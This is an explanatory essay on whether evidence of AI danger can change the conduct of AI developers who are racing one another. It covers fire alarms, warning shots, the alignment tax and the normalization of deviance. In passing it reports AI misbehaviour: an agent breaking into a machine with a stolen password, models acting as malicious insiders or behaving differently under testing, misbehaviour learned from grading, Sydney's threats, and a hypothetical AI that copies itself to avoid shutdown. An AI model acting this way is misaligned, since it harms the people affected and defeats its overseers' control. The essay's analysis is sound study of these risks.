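# Whether clear evidence of AI danger can move developers who are racing one another

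## What it would mean for evidence to move a developer

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers work on fixes, such as better training methods or closer monitoring. A large share of the work is gathering evidence. Researchers test a system, find that it deceives its users or breaks rules when nobody is watching, and publish the finding, partly in the hope that AI developers will spend more on safety or slow down. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for the same customers, investors and engineers, and one that slows down while its rivals carry on may never catch up.

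Writers on AI risk disagree about whether evidence can change the conduct of a developer in a race. Some doubt there will ever be a fire alarm, a signal that everyone knows everyone else has received, so that nobody is embarrassed to act on it. Others put their hope in a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that reveals the danger of a much larger harm. Both arguments are mostly about what it would take to convince people. Competition adds a separate difficulty, because a developer's leaders can be quite sure of the danger and still carry on.

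The plan behind this kind of research is easy to state. Researchers show that a system is dangerous, the developer sees it, and the developer spends more on safety or slows down. For that to work, four things have to hold in turn:

- Someone produces the evidence.
- The developer's leaders believe it.
- Acting on it is worth the cost to them.
- Someone with the authority to act does so.

Clear evidence is hard to produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold what only they know, such as which safety problems came up during development. Even when the evidence exists, people can fail to believe it. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion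 of a proposal for governing AI that includes a verification system, one commenter worried that the people in charge might explain the evidence away if it appeared.

Competition most directly affects what a developer stands to lose by acting on evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and that the bad incentives persist "even when evidence is available". Better experiments can make a danger easier to find and harder to deny, but they don't by themselves stop rivals from taking customers from a developer that responds.

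The other links also weaken, though less directly. Secrecy that protects a commercial lead also keeps evidence from outsiders. Leaders who would lose money by believing a finding have a reason to doubt it. Someone who is convinced by the evidence may not be free to act on it or even talk about it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, though another Anthropic investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

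### Legible evidence

Evidence is legible when people outside the group that produced it can check it, understand it and find it hard to explain away. A log of a harmful action is a good example. It might show that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, used a stolen password to enter a machine outside its closed test environment. An outsider can compare the log with the other machine's own records and see that something went wrong without a theory of how the agent thinks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers set a deliberately low threshold for reporting incidents of roughly this kind, including unauthorised actions and the acquisition of unexpected resources, and report them even when no catastrophe followed.

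Experiments tend to be less legible than incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, lists documented bad behaviour by AI models in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. One entry is an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found that models from every developer they tested sometimes behaved like a malicious insider, an employee who turns on his own company. Anyone can follow the transcripts, but the researchers invented the companies and the dilemmas, so an executive who would rather not act can reply that no real office works like that.

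The least legible evidence consists of theoretical arguments and measurements that need an expert to interpret them. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt's post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is an example of the second kind. It describes misbehaviour that Greenblatt attributes mainly to how developers grade models during training on tasks whose results are hard to check. He does not think the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging anything on purpose, but he thinks the underlying problem would end in existential catastrophe if nobody solved it. Getting from the behaviour to that conclusion takes a good deal of interpretation, and a developer could see the same behaviour as an ordinary product defect.

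Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives examples of theoretical problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research, and there is no log that demonstrates this.

Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, which Dai wrote implies that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while the problem remains open. He concluded that if leaders do wait for legible problems to be solved, solving one mainly brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems leaders cannot see. Making an illegible problem legible would then be almost as good as solving it.

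That argument depends on leaders waiting, and several people who replied to Dai doubted that they would. One called this premise "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pentagon was a customer and the incident was more embarrassing than dangerous. Another commenter expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe, though nobody has tested this forecast yet. A third thought that the danger was already legible and that elites ignored it because of money, power and the arms race, which would mean they lack a way to act without giving up much.

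The disagreement is a good reason to leave developers' responses out of the definition. Whether people can check and understand a piece of evidence is a separate question from whether a developer changes course because of it, and Dai's usage combines the two.

### Safety cost and competitive pressure

The safety cost is the money, time or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safer. AI researchers often call it the alignment tax. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. At one extreme, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so there is no reason to build the unsafe one. At the other, making the system safe means losing all of its performance.

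Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided what developers give up for safety into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the end of 2022. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the less safe version. A development tax is the researcher time, computing power and human feedback that go into the safety work. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the product can go on sale. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had made a similar division by asking whether a system can compete on performance, cost and date.

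Leike suggested a way to measure the performance tax. If a safer model needs T% more computing power when answering to match the unsafe model's score on a task, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 3 × 10%, or 30%. (Leike's post has 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra.) He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily.

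The other two parts can also be large. Leike roughly guessed that making InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5 to 20% to GPT-3's development cost. That training process took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could use it to produce a fairly good model in three months.

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, investment, staff or position that a company expects if it acts more cautiously than its rivals. It is separate from the safety cost. Leike observed that even a company with no competitors would have reasons to skimp on safety, since a weaker product is worth less to customers and delaying a release loses sales. Competition adds a further loss, which depends on what rivals do. If every developer paid the same safety cost, most of this extra loss would disappear.

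Leike's example was image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

The word "expects" matters in the definition because a developer decides before it knows whether the precaution was necessary. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the example of companies whose AI products embarrassed them. Afterwards they probably wished that they had paid for more testing, but beforehand a company worries more about a faster rival and the chance of wasting effort than about an accident. Young companies also fear going out of business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups have this fear despite their high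 valuations, and that the need to survive adds to the race for market dominance and pushes care against rare, very large accidents further below the efficient level.

A warning sign found at one company often applies to the others. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that serious misalignment in any leading model is evidence about how hard alignment is for every developer, and that each developer should explain why it does not expect the same in its own models. The first company to act on such evidence bears the burden of doing so, even though the evidence is relevant to the whole industry.

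Competition does not always make companies less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competitive pressure as a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choices lead to a result none of them wants, and traces its effects on testing, safety margins and the timing of releases. It also allows that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. If leaders believe that, evidence of danger is also evidence about their own future losses, and it can make them more cautious. The effect is strongest when the accident looks likely to happen soon and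 to be traceable to them.

Safety work sometimes benefits the developer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the possibility that a safer system might cost less or perform better than the alternative, and InstructGPT provides some support for it. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. But following instructions is the part of safety that customers want, and Leike noted that the comparison left out the effect of content restrictions. Developers don't need persuading when safety makes a system cheaper or better. The hard cases are those where it adds expense or hurts performance and customers don't notice the benefit.

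### A scale of responses

"The company responded" can mean almost anything, so it helps to rank the responses from weakest to strongest:

1. Statements. The developer acknowledges the danger or promises to do something about it.
2. More safety spending. It puts more staff, money or computing power into safety and leaves its release plans alone.
3. Safeguards on a release. The product goes out, with limits on what it will do or on who may use it.
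4. A delay. The developer puts off a release or a training run and intends to resume.
5. A halt. The developer stops the work and sets no date for starting again.

The order roughly follows how much of its position the developer puts at risk. A large safety budget may cost more money than a week's delay, but it doesn't give rivals an extra week. A promise counts as a statement until the developer keeps it. Some cases fall between a delay and a halt, such as the general slowing of progress that *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* prefers to stopping altogether, and where a pause belongs depends on how much of the company's work it covers. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.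 Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's step counts as a partial delay, and Anthropic's as a statement in favour of carrying on.

Lobbying for rules that bind everyone does not belong on this scale, because the five responses above are things a single actor can do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between reducing the cost of safety and getting it paid, either by persuading single actors or by helping a group to coordinate. A law makes rivals pay as well, so a company that believes the evidence but cannot bear the expense alone might sensibly leave its own products unchanged and ask for regulation. But a company also risks little by asking if it expects the legislature to ignore the request or plans to fight the details later. Its response to a particular bill is therefore better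 evidence of its intentions than a general call for rules.

### Six questions for each case

Other industries have faced evidence that their products were dangerous while they competed with one another. Tobacco, leaded gasoline, oil and CFCs (the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer) are among the best documented, and the AI developers' own record is now long enough to set beside them. Six questions make the cases comparable:

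1. What did people know, and who knew it?
2. How legible was the evidence to outsiders?
3. Who bore the harm?
4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone?
5. What did the firms do?
6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long?

Who bore the harm matters because it affects how much a firm loses by doing nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and when they fall on third parties. Customers can stop buying, but third parties have to sue or press for legislation. The cost of acting alone has to be judged as it looked at the time, including what the firm thought its rivals would do, because substitutes that seem obvious in hindsight may not have existed yet. What finally moved the firm may have been a court, a law or a cheaper product, in which case the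 evidence influenced the firm only through someone else, or had little effect.

History is a limited guide here. The best-known cases are famous largely because the firms resisted the evidence. Companies that quietly dropped a product after a worrying laboratory report left little record, so the known cases can show how evidence fails to move firms, but not how often. Cigarettes and leaded gasoline also caused harms that doctors could eventually count, while the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened yet.

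## The argument that there is no fire alarm for AI

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicted that no fire alarm would ever sound for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. He argued that people who waited for one before acting would act too late or not at all. He was disputing the assumption that the world will deal with the dangers of advanced AI once they are close enough to be obvious.

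### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room through a vent while people filled out a questionnaire. Some participants were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest were in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
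| One participant, alone | 75% of participants |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10% of participants |
| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups |

If each member of a group had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. In five of the eight groups nobody did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large. Gross notes in *Bystander intervention* that a variety of experiments have since replicated the broader effect, which is that people tend to help less when others are present.

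Latané and Darley thought that each participant saw the others staying calm and took this as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment. People don't want to look frightened in front of others who seem relaxed, and in his view they mistake this reluctance for doubt about whether there is a fire.

Yudkowsky based this argument on how people respond to fire alarms. Most alarms are false, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of one and finding a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of a fire. If people stayed in the smoky room because a fire seemed too unlikely, they should be even more reluctant to leave when an alarm rings, yet they usually leave without much fuss. He concluded that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

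A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose three colleagues have each read the same worrying memo in private. None can be sure that the others have read it, and whoever brings it up risks looking like an alarmist. If someone reads the memo aloud at a meeting, that uncertainty disappears, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. A fire alarm has the same effect. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody loses face by walking out.

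### Why Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AI

Yudkowsky accepted that there could be real evidence that AGI was near, but he claimed that people would always be able to argue about it.

Yudkowsky argued that an expert's confidence that a technology is distant is weak evidence that it is, because not seeing how to build something feels the same from two years away as from fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most other people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also called flight decades away when it really was.

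Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were especially likely to make this mistake because they judged the distance to AGI by how hard their own work was. Companies pay researchers to do what is difficult at the time, so the work will feel hard however far the field has come. But the tools improve quickly. When he asked about this on Twitter, the most common answer was that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

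He also doubted that the confident forecasts came from any real model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He found a similar problem in a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset, asked the same about every task, gave 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were guessing, though the order of the questions may explain some of it. The first group had already given dates for several individual occupations and may have given a later date for "all occupations" to be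 consistent.

Finally, people can reinterpret an achievement after it happens. Before 1997 some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to win at chess. Then IBM's Deep Blue used specialised methods to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the lesson was largely that chess is easier than it looks. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used much more general methods, but anyone who wanted to could dismiss it in the same way.

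This part of the argument has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists several proposed signs of AGI that AI has since achieved, including passing a Turing test and creating art, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. But it also reports that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because public awareness of AI rose afterwards and AI safety received much more attention. Yudkowsky had expected the uncertainty of 2017 to last until very near the end, but opinion can evidently shift a good deal without a signal that everyone accepts.

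The essay is also mostly about when AGI will arrive, rather than about evidence of danger. Someone can accept from the logs that an AI agent broke into another company's computers and still think that AGI is decades away. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect endless argument about how close AGI is, but they don't show that people will argue endlessly about whether a particular system did something dangerous.

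### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay, but in *Beyond fire alarms* she rejected its account of what alarms do, because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of part of the smoke experiment, this time with an alarm, the participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the one surrounded by actors stayed in the room. Nobody wrote up the rerun as a study, so it is little more than an anecdote, but it raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

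Grace thought alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people up and give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories they also have authority behind them, since anyone who stays inside will end up in an argument with the staff or the fire brigade. Whoever wrote the evacuation rule did so long before any smoke appeared and risked no embarrassment by being cautious. Grace suggested building an alarm for AI in the same way, by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting authoritative agreement on what should happen when a system reaches them.

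She also had doubts about the experiment itself:

- Groups and individuals behaved differently, but this doesn't show that the groups were the ones making a mistake. They had more people's impressions to go on, and they were right that there was no fire. As Gross points out, the first bystander studies staged emergencies that were not dangerous, so they are weak evidence about how groups behave when the danger is real.
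- Participants who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was something else, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two thought it was a truth gas. Grace did not consider this strong evidence against embarrassment, because people who want to avoid looking scared may talk themselves into a harmless explanation.
- In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they believed that four others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see what they did. Fear of looking foolish does not explain that very well.

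Diffusion of responsibility may explain the seizure result better. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* uses the term for people's tendency to feel less personal responsibility as the number of bystanders grows. If this is part of the problem with AI, an alarm might not help, because each developer and government agency could hear it, know that the others had heard it, and leave the response to them.

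Grace's larger disagreement was with the idea that people need a single alarm. She thought concern usually builds gradually. Someone half-jokingly mentions a worry, a friend doesn't laugh, they look into it, and eventually a few people risk their reputations by saying it openly, which makes it easier for the next person. As she understood it, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA came about this way, after a few scientists became worried about some experiments and faced opposition from other scientists until the end. Even an unmistakable event can leave people unsure what to do. Grace tentatively cited Hiroshima, since Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

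She made a good case that societies can respond to a danger without a fire alarm. But she wrote that, for AI, the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and she suspected that coordinated action would come too late. Gradual persuasion is a bigger problem when developers keep improving their systems while others make up their minds.

### Executives who already say that AI is dangerous

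Yudkowsky and Grace were both writing about people who hesitate to admit that they are worried, but the leaders of several AI developers have said publicly that AI might be catastrophic and built it anyway. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yudkowsky credits Elon Musk's tweets about Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence with making the subject much easier to discuss, and Musk later founded xAI.

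Embarrassment could still affect particular decisions. Grace observed that an alarm might make it acceptable to go and look when your own judgement tells you to jump out of the window. Similarly, a chief executive can talk about extinction in an interview without seeming strange, but investors may think he has lost his nerve if he cancels a launch because of one odd test result. An engineer may have a similar worry about raising that result with him. The fire alarm argument therefore applies better to actions inside these companies that could damage someone's reputation than to general statements about risk.

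Yudkowsky proposed a test for people who feel that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps them from acting. They imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate and also believes that a certain policy is the right response. If acting now feels very different, uncertainty about the date was not the real obstacle. The test works less well for the chief executive of a company in a race. If everyone thought that pausing was right, he could stop worrying about looking foolish, but he could also expect his rivals to pause, so the test can't separate the two concerns. He would instead have to imagine that everyone agreed about the danger and nobody would mock him for stopping, but his competitors carried on. If he would still keep going, an alarm would not change his mind.

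### Could developers' own staff sound the alarm?

Grace thought that a public figure's warning could be more like a fire alarm than a technical result such as AlphaGo is, because the speaker takes responsibility for judging the danger. When developers' own staff make a joint public statement, such as the letter of July 2026, employees who were privately worried also learn that their colleagues are worried, and they all learn that the others know. If the signatories come from several companies, each company's leaders learn that staff at rival companies share the concern. Employees are also harder to dismiss as outsiders who don't understand the technology, because they have seen the systems up close.

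But a statement makes only its contents and signatories common knowledge. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings because they have learned that the sound means they should leave. A letter calling for caution has no agreed response, so one executive might order another round of tests where another would stop training. Staff who don't sign may agree but fear for their jobs, and outsiders can easily mistake their silence for disagreement. Grace also warned that concern can become a sign of belonging to one camp. This gives people in that camp the confidence to speak, but may make it harder for the other camp to join them.

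A letter of this kind is most useful to leaders who already want to slow down and need a reason they can defend to their board, much as an alarm gives someone who has been wondering about a smell of smoke a reason to act. It does less for leaders who don't want to slow down.

### When staying has a benefit

The participants in the smoke-filled room gave up almost nothing by leaving. A company that has something to lose is more like the customers in a 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert, Ed Galea, who said that customers who had paid for their meals saw the smoke and heard the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. She thought they probably ignored the alarm for social reasons, though she was unsure how strong the evidence was. If Galea's account is right, they also stayed because they did not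 want to waste a meal they had paid for.

Similarly, a developer under competitive pressure may still gain by continuing development even if its leaders know about the danger, know that every other developer knows, and have no fear of looking foolish.

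## Whether a warning shot would change what developers and governments do

People who hope for a warning shot expect it to do more than a fire alarm could. A fire alarm mainly makes it acceptable to act on a worry people already have, whereas a warning shot gives them new evidence about how large the danger is. If the evidence is strong enough, a developer might decide that continuing would be worse for it than falling behind.

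If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the harm is real, but the accident is poor evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. In its catalogue of past warning signs from several industries, AI Impacts rates each event's harm separately from its relevance to the problem campaigners cared about.

Writers on AI disagree about how much harm an event must cause to count as a warning shot. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the term for cases in which an AI visibly causes significant damage. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* includes any public display of misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend, as long as it doesn't threaten humanity's existence. The AI break-ins of 2026 arguably meet the lower standard, and whether they meet the higher one is debatable.

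### Why people hope for one

A catastrophe caused by AI sounds like science fiction to many politicians and voters. Some people hope that a real event would make the danger concrete while there was still time to act.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that a warning shot now seems more plausible than early writers on AI risk often assumed. They thought a system would seem fine until it was too powerful to stop. But models are very good at some things and bad at others, and progress has been more gradual than those writers expected, so a system might well try something alarming and fail.

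A warning shot could open what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window. In his account, major change becomes possible when an undeniable problem, a ready and workable solution, and favourable politics coincide. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a small window. The chatbot had 100 million users within two months, and over the next year or so several governments set up AI safety institutes. But Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park produced only non-binding declarations.

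### COVID-19 as a test

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that the world had already failed to act on one warning shot, the COVID-19 pandemic. It had killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and the United States was still funding some of it. Soares thought this research should have been far easier to restrict than AI, because hardly anyone makes money from it and governments often pay for it themselves. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is much more abstract.

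Several people who replied thought he was reading too much into one case. One commenter listed occasions when governments had acted firmly:

- the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001
- the repair of the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000
- the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons
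- the tracking of asteroids

A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever had.

The list is also less encouraging for a race than it looks, because neither the Y2K repairs nor Nunn-Lugar required anyone to give up a lead. A company that fixed its Y2K bugs protected itself whatever its rivals did, and Nunn-Lugar offered money to countries that were struggling to look after their weapons.

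Soares's claim that people who tried to improve pandemic policy had achieved approximately nothing now seems too strong. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That year the members of the World Health Organization also adopted a binding pandemic treaty, although it took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. These steps came about five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, which is a long delay if the danger from AI is growing as fast as AI capabilities have.

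The LessWrong author "lc" thought COVID-19 was the wrong comparison. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* argues that people treat a pandemic as a natural event, whereas the public, the press and politicians could blame an AI company for a disaster it caused. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is not conclusively known to have killed anyone, yet "lc" credits it with regulation that made new American reactors prohibitively expensive. "lc" expects the response to an AI disaster to be very large, though probably clumsy, like the response to 11 September.

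Some commenters pointed out that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory. If so, the response to a disaster depends on how quickly people agree on its cause, and they may not agree quickly about AI. If a nuclear warhead went off and some experts blamed an AI for hacking the controls while others blamed terrorists or poor security, the public might still be unsure a year later. Another commenter expected large disasters to bring strong regulation, but thought that small ones, from weaker systems, were more likely and would not bring it. "lc" accepted that several factors explained the different responses to COVID-19 and Three Mile Island.

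One reply to Soares suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law, a possibility the argument about governments leaves out. A slowdown could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. COVID-19 is a weak test of whether companies would slow down, because no companies were racing to sell gain-of-function research.

### Would anyone recognise it?

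In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event rather than something they observe. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the problem, and fans made memes. Nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. Someone who promises to take the danger seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, since they will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them of the danger.

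People can partly escape this circle by agreeing in advance on what would count. One suggestion on LessWrong was to ask politicians and military leaders to accept, before a demonstration, that a particular result would require action. It is still unclear how far the result would move them. In a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock and others, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise this to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

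Those figures are people's guesses about their own reactions, and real deaths would probably affect them more than imagined ones. Even so, they expected a test result about a system's abilities to move them further than a very large death toll would. They apparently cared whether an event was relevant to the catastrophe in question, and an event can do great harm without being relevant to it.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a warning shot works only on people who are ready to interpret it. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story want to debate end-of-life care instead.

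ChatGPT was a warning shot for Elmore. She knew enough about linguistics to have strong expectations about what computers could not do, and when ChatGPT proved them wrong, she left her job to campaign. Most other users did not react this way. She concludes that campaigners have to explain the risk before a warning shot happens, and that this is the same work they would do if none were coming. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* is more pessimistic, because it doubts that societies can still take in a warning as they once did, now that their sources of information have deteriorated so much.

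Elmore's argument applies better to the public than to AI developers. Developers' leaders already know the theory and can read the logs of what their systems did, so a week of confusing news coverage should not keep them from understanding an incident.

A commenter on Elmore's essay thought the main benefit of accidents was technical, because AI engineers could study them to prevent the next one, as investigators do with every air crash. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, casts doubt on this comparison. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to work out exactly what had gone wrong. AI developers don't understand their models nearly as well, so they may only be able to suppress the behaviour they happened to see.

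### When a warning attracts investment

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought a warning shot was more likely to make things worse than better. He had in mind an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September and at least a tenth as deadly. For a warning shot in 2023, he guessed an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make it a lot better. He stressed that these numbers were unstable and that he had little confidence in them.

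Bensinger's most relevant reason is that a disaster might convince people that AI is extremely powerful and that they need to invest more in it. He also expected the places with the most careful developers to adopt the strictest rules, which would help careless developers catch up. And people don't learn what to do by being frightened. He argued that solving the problem requires getting many decisions right, and that a random shock is more likely to disrupt a right decision than to correct a wrong one.

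This last argument is weaker if the world is already on course for disaster, as Bensinger believed, because there is less to disrupt. He accepted that people in a desperate position may have to gamble, but thought this was very different from expecting the gamble to succeed.

Whether a warning shot attracts investment probably depends on what it reveals. If an AI wrote software that let one drone defeat ten, generals would want to buy it. An AI that wrecked its own customer's business would put buyers off. It is harder to predict the response to cases in between, such as an AI that breaks into well-defended computers, which has shown that it is dangerous but could also be valuable to anyone who wants to attack or defend a network.

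### How near misses become normal

When a near miss does no lasting damage, people can conclude that the risk was acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed more tolerable to engineers. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. By then, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to delay.

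The shuttle programme's 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, which hardly anyone would accept in an aircraft, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and argue that AI developers have all of them at once:

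- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Boeing modified its old 737 because Airbus had announced a rival aircraft and a new design would have taken longer. In AI, a worrying test result can hold up a release while competitors carry on.
- False assurance comes from past success. When a developer releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people treat this as support for both the model and the tests, although the next model will be more capable.
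- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, often without anyone meaning to hide it. A safety team may write up a problem that never influences the decision to release.
- Oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and AI developers largely write and apply their own safety policies.

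All of this can happen without bad faith. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the same pressures affect how people interpret the results.

They chose their cases from famous disasters and acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. Their evidence about AI companies is also uneven. Safety researchers who resign in public have shown that they disagreed with their employers, but the leaders may have heard their concerns and decided to go ahead anyway, which would be a problem of incentives more than of secrecy.

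If the theory is right, though, a run of minor incidents could make developers less cautious. That would depend on whether they saw each incident as a near-disaster or as evidence that the safeguards worked.

### Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry is a good test of these arguments because it has had several large warnings with different results. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other equipment failures and operators' mistakes followed, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days earlier, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up. This timing fits Elmore's claim that an audience needs preparation.

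According to the Nuclear Energy Institute (1999), the industry's trade association, a similar valve had already stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there worked out what was happening in time to prevent an accident, but nobody passed the information on to other plants.

After Three Mile Island, the American regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. Just Security notes that public support for nuclear power had also fallen a long way by the mid-1980s. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. This seems to strongly support "lc", but the accident was not the only cause. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast.

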